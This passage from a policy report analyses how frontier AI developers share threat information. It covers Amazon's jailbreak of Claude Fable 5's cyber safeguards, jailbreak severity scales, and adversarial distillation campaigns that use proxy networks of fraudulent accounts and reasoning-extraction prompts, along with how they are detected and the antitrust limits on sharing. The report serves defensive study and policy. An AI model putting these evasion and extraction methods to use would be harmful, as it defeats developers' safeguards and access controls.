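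The Forum's six companies can manage without some of what a larger sharing center provides. FS-ISAC needs analysts partly because thousands of banks can't all question the sender of a report, whereas a safety researcher at Meta can ask her counterpart at Google directly. A finding about a dangerous capability can also usually wait a few days. Companies need to hear about a theft of model weights sooner, because an intruder may finish copying them overnight, and a rival that learns of the theft the next day can only check whether the same intruder has broken into its own systems.

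The Forum has only six members, so leaving a name off a report does little to hide its source. A member that receives an unsigned report knows it came from one of the other five companies, and if the report describes a flaw in a particular model, it probably came from the company that made the model. The small membership also makes free-riding harder to hide. The other five will notice if an AI developer sends nothing for a year, whereas a bank that never contributes to FS-ISAC is one of thousands of members.

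The government is not a party to the exchange. Many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US body that tests advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum told a National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop in May 2026 that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting. As at FS-ISAC, this separation should make members more candid. But if three developers each report one odd incident to the government, officials have to notice the pattern themselves.

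### The Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026, one member found a flaw in another's product, the situation described in the agreement's first category. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks, on June 9. Within days, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that bypassed those safeguards, and Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon could have used the Forum's channel or contacted Anthropic directly, since it is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

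The finding also reached the White House after a previously scheduled call involving Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Anthropic, the government issued an export control directive on June 12 after learning of Amazon's report. Access to the model stopped, and Anthropic later restored it worldwide.

The Forum's limits on use could not have prevented this, because they bind only companies that receive information. Amazon had discovered the jailbreak itself, so it was free to tell anyone. The other members will have noticed that a rival's private finding can lead to a product's removal from the market within three days. Some may now be less willing to test one another's models, or more cautious about reporting to the developer. The members also have a stronger reason to agree in advance on how serious a given jailbreak is.

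No agreed scale existed at the time, as Anthropic pointed out when it proposed one in July with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft grades a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 4 on the basis of four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- On how many kinds of task does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
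- How easily can an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the grade is 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw that NERC alerted utilities about. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would get a 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Reviewers may raise the calculated grade but not lower it.

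In November the Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. A shared scale would make the sharing agreement much more useful, because recipients could tell at once whether a warning needs an urgent response. It would not stop a member from going to the government, but officials would at least have a numerical rating of the jailbreak's severity.

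### Developers outside the agreement

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the Chinese developers, and the many smaller companies that build products on other companies' models are not members. A jailbreak often works on models from several developers, so if the six members block one, an attacker can try it against a company that never received the warning.

The Forum said in February 2026 that it would pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI developers, and it was still working on this in May. Its list of publications included no announcement of a pilot by September. Newcomers would presumably have to accept the same limits on use, and existing members would have to trust them with attacks that work on the members' products. That trust is largely missing with Chinese developers, because OpenAI accuses one of them, DeepSeek, of copying its models.

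A company also has to act on the warnings it receives for them to be useful. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper, an AI safety researcher, emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

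Independent researchers are outside the agreement too, though they find many of the flaws. Google and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but only if the researcher signs a confidentiality agreement. If the jailbreak also works on a rival's model, it is unclear whether the researcher may tell the rival.

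The Forum's agreement could partly fix this, because the company that bought the jailbreak could pass it on to the other five. The Forum hasn't published whether companies do this. Anthropic has since opened a program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers warn other affected developers themselves. That is better for everyone outside the Forum, though it covers only one kind of jailbreak on one model.

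### Public threat reports

Members also publish some of what they learn about attackers. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, drew on several of these reports in congressional testimony on June 4, 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). One was an August 2025 Anthropic report on relatively unskilled criminals who profited from hacking with AI, partly by selling ransomware that AI had written. In November 2025, Google's threat analysts reported on the first known malicious program that used general-purpose AI models to write harmful functions while it ran. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published accounts of adversarial distillation in February 2026.

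Public reports reach companies outside the agreement and let outsiders check the claims. A security company that has seen the same criminals can compare Anthropic's account with its own evidence, which it could not do with a warning that only six companies receive.

Attackers can read the reports too, so a developer has good reason to leave out the account patterns it used to recognize them, and to wait until it has closed the accounts before publishing. Each company also chooses which cases to report, so it can omit those in which its safeguards failed badly.

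The two channels therefore work best in sequence, with the private warning first. In its early rehearsals, the Forum published first and briefed afterward, which was easier for the lawyers but less useful against an attack in progress.

### The case for existing channels

Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than build new institutions. He argued that this would be faster and more effective because the companies and officials involved already trust one another. He said the Forum's agreement complements the ISACs and the developers' own contacts with the government. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had voluntarily given to an agency. He also wanted the channels to carry a few meaningful warnings instead of a large volume of data.

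Much of this is persuasive. The Forum took a year to negotiate an agreement among six willing companies, and a new body with more members would probably need longer. The proposed AI-ISAC would have to persuade the same developers to send it the same information. Members also have reason to be wary of a new organization whose staff they don't know.

In the same testimony, however, Meserole said that policymakers had been poorly informed about how fast models were improving at hacking, even though the improvement followed a trend that had been visible for years. By then the six developers had been free to tell one another about such capabilities for more than a year, but officials were not part of that exchange, so it did not inform them. Congress may reasonably conclude that strengthening a channel among companies won't keep the government informed unless someone also connects the government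 to it.

The main objection is that a members-only organization can't show outsiders that it works. Members can judge the warnings they receive, but everyone else has to rely on the Forum's own account, and the Forum is funded by those members. Successful warnings are also hard for outsiders to detect, because the attacks they prevent never happen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask members to use the channel heavily and publish how much they use it.

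They would also like an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, warn every affected developer at the same time, and publish how long each model's developer took to fix them. Their precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. It gives companies a limited time to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public, so no company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely. The Forum has not described any such deadline. Its members are unlikely to volunteer figures for each model because customers could use them to rank the companies, but annual totals for the whole group would reveal very little about any one company.

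Three of the Forum's six members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a standards body for AI safety that would operate without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overrule it. Without similar oversight, the new body would have the same difficulty as the Forum in convincing outsiders, unless it let independent auditors see what its members do.

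## Adversarial distillation in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that outsiders were collecting their models' answers in bulk to train models of their own. Exchanging information about this practice, known as adversarial distillation, soon became the most widely reported use of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. Pooling evidence should help because one campaign can target several developers, each of which sees only its own part. But competitors find sharing awkward because much of the evidence is customer records and the most immediate harm is lost sales.

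### How a campaign works

Distillation is an ordinary technique in which a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones this way, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a policy research center at Georgetown University. Academics also distill commercial models, and developers mostly accept this as long as nobody builds a competing product.

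A lab that wants to build a competing product by distilling a model first needs access to that model. Anthropic does not sell its model, Claude, in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese labs get around this by using proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

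The lab then writes prompts aimed at the abilities it wants. The simplest prompts produce answers for the student to imitate. Others extract reasoning, which is valuable because developers often show users only a summary of how a model reached its answer. In one campaign, the lab asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A lab can also have the teacher grade the student's answers or write tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practice on. None of this copies the teacher's weights. Toner points out that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model.

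A single prompt from a distillation campaign usually looks harmless. In Anthropic's example, the prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business customer might ask. The campaign becomes visible when hundreds of accounts send variations of that prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts may also share a payment method, send their requests at coordinated times or connect from related network addresses. Anthropic has built software that looks for these patterns across many accounts.

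### The disclosures of February 2026

On February 12, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China that users of accounts linked to employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI said they used third-party routers that hide where a request comes from, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo's report of the letter for Reuters. Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defenses.

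Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out the same day. It describes one campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. They told Gemini to keep its thinking in the user's language, and the range of questions suggested they wanted to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

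In the most detailed report, published on February 23, Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Accused developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
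| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fit its public product plans |

The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic does not give the period, but over a month that would be about 22 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would therefore catch few of these accounts unless it also caught many honest customers. Some accounts may have been much more active than the average, though.

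MiniMax was responsible for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for under 1%. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Other developers need a warning within hours to stop such a campaign before it changes course.

These are the companies' own accusations against competitors. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions and says industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms, but it published no account records or network addresses that an outsider could check. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. That summer, China's Ministry of Commerce said similar US accusations "lack any actual evidence" and claimed that many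 US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. She describes all three February disclosures as reports about Chinese firms, but Google attributed the attempts it saw to unnamed companies and researchers around the world.

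### What pooling could add

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a lab spreads 9,000 accounts evenly across three providers. Each provider raises an alarm when it finds 5,000 suspicious accounts that seem linked, but each sees only 3,000, so none does. If the providers pool their information, they see a cluster of 9,000, which is above the threshold.

This works only if something links the accounts, such as a common payment source. If the providers instead added up everything that looked odd, they would also add up their false alarms. They might then have to raise the joint threshold to 15,000, and the campaign would escape detection again. They also have to share information before any of them is sure it is under attack, which means sending rivals the details of some innocent customers.

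The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has listed four kinds of information that companies could usefully share, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Each exposes customers in a different way.

| Information | What a rival could find with it | What it may reveal about customers |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as an email address or payment reference | Other accounts that the same person or reseller opened | Who the customer is and how he pays |
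| Network origins | Traffic from the same proxy service | The customer's approximate location, and who else uses the service |
| Behavior patterns | Coordinated accounts under new names | How much a customer uses the model, when and for what kind of work |
| Hashed prompts | The same prompt on another service | Nothing readable, but a rival that guesses the prompt can confirm that someone sent it |

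Hashed prompts protect customers best, but like lists of known jailbreaks, they fail as soon as someone changes a word. Anthropic saw variations rather than exact copies. Providers could instead hash a phrase that recurs in every version, but this would work only until the lab reworded the phrase. Behavior patterns are harder to disguise, because a lab that wants millions of answers about coding still has to send that many coding questions.

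Network addresses carry the largest risk of a mistake because proxy services also carry requests from unrelated users. A listed address is better treated as a reason to investigate than as grounds for a block.

The companies also have their own secrets to protect. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, warns that the exchange could involve large amounts of user data or information that companies use to set prices. A list of a developer's heaviest users, for example, would help a rival's sales team as well as its security team. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing only the details that link suspicious accounts, not what each customer spends.

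### What the companies really shared

On February 23, Anthropic reported that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. On April 6, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed its own participation.

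Meserole, the Forum's director, later gave a much more modest account in testimony that Just Security quotes. He said that, on antitrust grounds, members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation" about countering it.

Both statements can be true, because a company can send a rival a suspicious network address without explaining how its detection software works or agreeing on what either will do about the account using it. Anthropic may also have sent its indicators directly to other developers, in which case Meserole's description of the Forum would not cover those exchanges. The evidence supports only the conclusions that companies shared some indicators, that at least OpenAI took part through the Forum, and that members had not discussed a joint defense there when Meserole testified. Nobody has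 published how many indicators the companies exchanged or identified an account that one developer closed because of another's warning.

Later reports made the exchange sound better established than this. The FDD brief says the companies "announced plans" on April 6, but Bloomberg was describing an exchange already under way and relied mostly on unnamed people. Toner told the Senate two weeks later that AI companies share some information about distillation under the 2015 Act, but her source was the same Bloomberg report. Her private conversations also suggested that company lawyers were advising limits on the sharing to avoid antitrust liability.

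The Just Security article goes too far in the other direction in saying that US companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation, since it also acknowledges limited collaboration. Its authors helped develop a legislative proposal to loosen the antitrust limits, so they have a reason to emphasize the lack of collaboration. Meserole also had an interest, because he had asked Congress for clearer guidance, particularly on distillation. But he was describing his own members' failure, which is more believable than a claim of success would have been.

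Without a joint defense, each developer protects itself. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the routes that distillers exploited most. Google uses defenses that can make its models' answers less useful for training a student model. A lab that finds one developer's model too difficult to distill can switch to a comparable model from another, so the protection of all developers depends largely on the least careful one. Sharing addresses does little to change this. Developers would have to agree on, for example, minimum checks for new customers or who gets early access to a new model, and members had avoided discussing such measures.

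### Security threat or lost sales

Critics can reasonably question whether adversarial distillation is a security problem. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed person who said US officials estimate that American labs lose billions of dollars a year in profit to it. Chinese developers give many of their models away, and Tech Brew's *AI's biggest rivals unite against China* says the financial threat "likely looms larger" for the American companies than the danger to the public. These companies cannot copyright a model's outputs under US law, so they complain that distillation breaches their terms of service. Google says distillation does not typically put average users at risk, because it does not threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the service.

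Meserole told Congress in June that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A developer that runs its own model can add filters that block dangerous requests. If another lab distills that model and publishes the weights of the resulting student model, anyone can run the student without filters. The student may still have learned to refuse some requests, but a user can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

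That argument is correct, but most of it applies to any powerful model with published weights, including one trained without stolen answers. The added risk from distillation is that it may let a lab reach a dangerous level of capability sooner than it could alone. The dispute is mainly about how much sooner, which nobody has measured well.

Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut this lead to four to six months. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed less. Models with published weights trailed closed ones by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. Neither comparison separates the effect of distillation from the effects of everything else Chinese developers did in that time. Toner thinks several other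 factors matter at least as much, including the developers' own innovation.

The prompts in Anthropic's report were aimed at coding, tool use and reasoning, the abilities that customers pay for, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone tried to extract knowledge about weapons. But a model that is better at coding is probably also better at finding flaws in other people's software, so the commercial and the dangerous abilities are hard to separate.

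Distillation therefore harms developers commercially and plausibly harms security too, though how much is unknown. These harms justify sharing information about fraudulent accounts and the services that resell them, particularly since the same services could hide criminals who want help with hacking. The case for joint limits on what customers may buy is weaker, because such limits could protect developers' profits even if they did nothing for security. Toner similarly prefers measures that help against several threats at once. She warns that a campaign against distillation alone could take staff away from detecting Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks.

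### The April pledge and what followed

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill US models. He did not name any companies (Defense One, 2026). According to a summary by Digital Policy Alert, he also acknowledged that the resulting models do not fully replicate the originals, though they perform comparably on selected tests at lower cost.

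Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out four commitments by the administration: to tell US developers about the attackers and their tactics, enable companies "to better coordinate" against them, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Sharing information could help developers a great deal, because intelligence agencies may know who is behind a proxy service when the developer sees only the accounts. The commitment on coordination addressed the problem Meserole later described, but Kratsios gave no details of how the government would carry it out. The Next Web pointed out that the memorandum was a nonbinding policy statement, and the White House did not answer when Security Management asked for more information.

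The US government moved faster against the accused companies than to help the AI companies they allegedly targeted cooperate. On April 24, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June, President Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, including Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

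The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 after a session on April 22. The bill would have the Commerce Department set up a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to report attacks, and identify and publicly list attackers and account resellers. The president could then impose sanctions. *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, criticizes the bill for not addressing the antitrust and privacy obstacles to sharing information between companies. Under the bill, a developer could report a campaign to the government and still be unsure whether it could tell a rival. The bill would also require officials to study how much distillation contributes to each lab's models, which might supply the missing evidence about time.

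The dispute intensified again after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before K3, and US export controls had kept it off the market for 18 of those days, so its answers could have contributed only to the last stage of K3's development. This is possible, given how quickly the accounts that Anthropic linked to MiniMax had switched to a new model, but Fable 5 would then account for only a small part of K3's abilities.

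A bipartisan bill introduced on July 23 would give companies antitrust protection for working together on AI security risks, including distillation. Neither the Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission had issued guidance on such cooperation when the Just Security article on antitrust appeared, after the bill's introduction and at least three months after Kratsios promised to make cooperation easier.

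## What competition law lets AI developers share

US competition law, or antitrust law, rarely prevents a company from warning a rival about an attacker. It is far stricter about rivals agreeing on which customers to refuse or when to release a product. AI developers facing adversarial distillation might want to do all of these things, and a discussion of one can easily lead to another. Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation, and he attributed this to antitrust law. Whether the law would have prevented such a discussion depends on what the members would have said.

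### When an agreement breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a developer that decides alone to delay its model because of an alarming test result. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. Section 1 did not prevent OpenAI from doing so alone, but it would have applied if OpenAI had paused in return for a rival's promise to do the same.

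*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that OpenAI's charter comes close to this line. The charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist the other project without that project's consent, so carrying out the promise might amount to an agreement between competitors to restrict output. The problem remains theoretical because the charter is so vague about what would trigger the promise.

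Courts judge agreements in one of two ways. Some, such as agreements to fix prices or divide a market, are illegal per se. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies may not argue that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases because they must first prove the harm, often with years of market data.

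Which of the two tests courts apply depends partly on whether a restriction serves a larger project. According to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*, courts generally treat a "naked" agreement to coordinate prices as illegal per se, but they apply the rule of reason to restrictions that support a legitimate collaboration. For example, two developers might build a joint evaluation for dangerous biological knowledge and agree to keep its questions secret. The secrecy restricts both developers, but the evaluation would be worthless without it.

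Even under the rule of reason, safety arguments are unlikely to justify a restraint on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defense, because the Sherman Act rests on the premise that competition is good and does not let competitors decide otherwise for their own market. Developers who defend an agreement to delay releasing models by arguing that a race to release them is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

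### How courts judge an exchange of information

Competitors can break Section 1 by exchanging information, even if they never agree on how to use it. In *Container Corporation* (1969), 18 companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped in the southeastern United States told one another, on request, the price they had last quoted to a particular customer. None of them promised to match it. The Supreme Court still found a violation, because in a market with few sellers and identical products the exchange tended to keep prices from falling.

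In *Gypsum* (1978), wallboard makers telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering. They said they needed to do this to comply with another law, which allowed them to cut a price for one customer to match a competitor's offer. The Supreme Court did not accept that purpose as a general excuse. But it wrote that exchanges of information do not always harm competition and can even improve it, so courts should look at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

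A federal appeals court turned this into a more detailed test in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). An employee accused Exxon and 13 other oil companies of exchanging detailed salary data to hold down pay, and the court allowed her suit to proceed. It said an exchange is more suspect if the information is current, if it can be traced to particular companies or transactions, and if the public cannot see it, so sharing old, publicly available averages is much safer.

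Frontier AI developers do badly on the first part of this analysis because there are so few of them. They would also fail much of the second part if a court applied it mechanically, because threat indicators need to be current, specific and secret to be useful. But the court in *Todd* asked about these features because they make it easier for companies to coordinate pay or prices, and the address of an intruder's server doesn't help companies do that.

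An older case, *Cement Manufacturers* (1925), is more helpful to developers. Cement makers had told one another about builders who exploited a common type of contract to get more cement than they were entitled to. The Supreme Court held that companies may share information to protect themselves from fraud, as long as each remains free to decide whether to act on it. The Court distinguished the case in *Container* (1969). A warning about accounts opened with stolen payment cards closely resembles a warning about dishonest builders.

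Sharing information through a center does not make the sharing lawful. Agri Stats, which gathered data from competing meat processors and circulated it among them, settled a case with the Department of Justice (DOJ) on September 12, 2026. *DOJ-Agri Stats Settlement Offers Key Benchmarking Lessons* (Katerberg and Ortega Alvarez, 2026) treats the settlement as guidance for anyone who compares competitors' figures. An ISAC protects its members by leaving information such as prices and customers' spending out of its reports.

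### From a warning to a joint decision

In the simplest case, a developer discovers that someone has tried to copy its model weights and sends the intruder's server address to five rivals. Each rival decides for itself whether to block the address. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to identify anyone the exchange had harmed. The main risk is that the report includes extra material, such as which customers were using the affected system and how much they paid.

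Sharing a report about a dangerous capability is riskier under competition law, because the report reveals what the sender's next product can do and perhaps roughly when to expect it. The sender can lower this risk by sharing the test questions and scoring method without its own model's score, so that rivals can check their own models without learning much about the sender's. The Forum's limits on how members may use shared information also help, because they support the claim that members share it for safety.

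Agreeing to bar a customer is riskier. Suppose six developers receive evidence that one company is running thousands of fraudulent accounts. Each could search its own records and close the accounts that break its terms, much as each cement maker decided for itself whether to deliver. If the six instead agree not to serve the company, their agreement is a boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts per se, especially when companies with market power cut a competitor off from something it needs. A company that distills models is usually also a competitor, so the developers would be jointly denying a rival access to a tool.

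The developers would have a decent defense, since the company had obtained access by fraud. A court might well apply the rule of reason and accept it. But the developers might have accused the wrong company. A startup that lost every major supplier on the same day because of a mistaken report would have a sympathetic case and nothing to lose by suing. Even if the developers had never agreed on a ban, the startup's lawyers would point to the simultaneous closures as evidence that they had. The developers' best answer would be a record showing that each had checked the accusation against its own logs.

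Agreeing to delay a model carries the most antitrust risk. Suppose two developers have unreleased models that can each write working attacks on power grid controls, and they agree to hold the models back for three months. During that time, customers could not buy either model, and the companies would not compete to release first. A plaintiff would call this an agreement to restrict output, which Felstead notes is a classic target of the Sherman Act. A Just Security article that favors such cooperation also warns that coordinated limits on release might be illegal per se, and that public safety is a weak defense even under the rule of reason.

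| | Sharing an indicator | Barring a customer | Delaying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision the companies make jointly | None | Whether to serve one customer | When all customers get the product |
| Who could claim harm | Almost nobody | The customer | Every would-be buyer |
| Likely legal test | Rule of reason | Rule of reason, or per se for some boycotts | Possibly per se |
| Safer alternative | Leave out prices and customer details | Share the evidence and decide separately | Delay separately, or ask the government to require a delay |

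The risk rises from left to right because the companies hand over more of the decisions they would otherwise make as competitors. A delay that supports a specific joint repair would be easier to defend than the table suggests. For instance, if two developers found the same flaw in software they both use, they might agree not to release anything built on it until they had tested a fix. An agreement to go slower until safety research catches up has no such clear end point.

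Companies can also lobby the government together for a rule that would delay all of them. Antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even for a law that would limit competition. If Congress then required every developer to wait 90 days, they would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement among themselves.

Public debate often confuses sharing threat information with agreeing to slow development. Holland & Knight reports that on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the development of new capabilities while safety research caught up, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call that day. Much of the antitrust debate since then has been about this coordinated slowdown. Legal doubts about a slowdown are no reason to stop developers from sending rivals lists of hostile servers.

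### The cost of losing

DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but a company that satisfies both can still face lawsuits. Customers and competitors may sue under federal law for three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, and states have their own antitrust laws.

In a hypothetical case, customers pay a group of developers a total of $1 billion a month, and a jury finds that the developers' joint delay kept prices 5% too high for three months. The customers lost $150 million, so the judgment would be three times that, $450 million, plus their lawyers' fees. They could collect all of it from any one of the developers.

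Sharing a threat indicator is very unlikely to lead a court to find that an AI developer broke competition law. A lawsuit is still expensive, because the plaintiff may demand years of internal messages before the court rules. In-house lawyers are also much more likely to hear about a conversation they approved that led to a lawsuit than about a harmless one they blocked, so they have a reason to be more cautious than the case law requires.

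### The reassurance companies already have

DOJ first approved a sharing arrangement of this kind in 2000, when it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by utilities, that it did not intend to challenge a planned exchange of information about cyberattacks. The plan ruled out discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. Utilities can easily discuss an intruder without mentioning future products, but AI developers will find this harder when the danger is a capability of an unreleased model.

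In April 2014, DOJ and the FTC extended this reassurance to every industry. Some companies had told them that lawyers were advising against sharing threat information with competitors. The agencies responded in a joint statement, quoted by Just Security, that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement distinguished indicators, threat signatures and defensive measures, which it covered, from information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans, according to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. Addresses of hostile servers clearly belong to the first group, but the account records that reveal distillation are information about customers.

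Congress turned that reassurance into law 20 months later. Under the 2015 Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another prevent or investigate an attack. The exemption also protects them from private antitrust suits, whereas the 2014 statement only describes how two agencies intend to act. The Act does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of price information, customer lists or plans for future competition. Its narrow definitions also make it unclear whether the exemption covers information about jailbreaks and many distillation accounts. Since 2025, Congress has kept the Act in force through short extensions.

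Companies with an unusual plan can ask DOJ for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that an answer often takes months, which is too slow when researchers find a flaw that other companies' models share. This objection is strong for a single urgent warning but weaker for a standing arrangement such as the Forum's, because the members could have requested a letter during the year they spent negotiating it.

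The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a venture that has notified the government pays only actual damages if it loses. Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the law covers testing and the exchange of research information. However, it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint delay. The developers in the earlier example would owe $150 million instead of $450 million only if their offense were one the Act covers. The Act is also poorly suited to informal contact between researchers, because its notification process assumes a formal venture.

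Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which DOJ and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally bring a case. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, a limit the Forum's six members would presumably exceed. Another covered research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it, which might have helped a smaller group of developers. Neither zone applied to agreements that are illegal per se.

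The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Felstead reports that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The withdrawal did not change the law, and it left the 2014 statement in place. But it removed the most convenient official document for a lawyer to cite when approving a new kind of cooperation.

By July 2026, DOJ and the FTC were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Stanley Woodward, head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, spoke publicly about possible guidance on AI safety. No such guidance appears to have followed, and in mid-November antitrust experts were still recommending it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

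### The bill of July 2026

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create an antitrust exemption specifically for AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a House version. The bill covers six kinds of risk. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the bill.

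| Covered risk | What might qualify |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distills, weaponizes or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | A military laboratory copies model weights |
| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model guides a novice through growing a pathogen |
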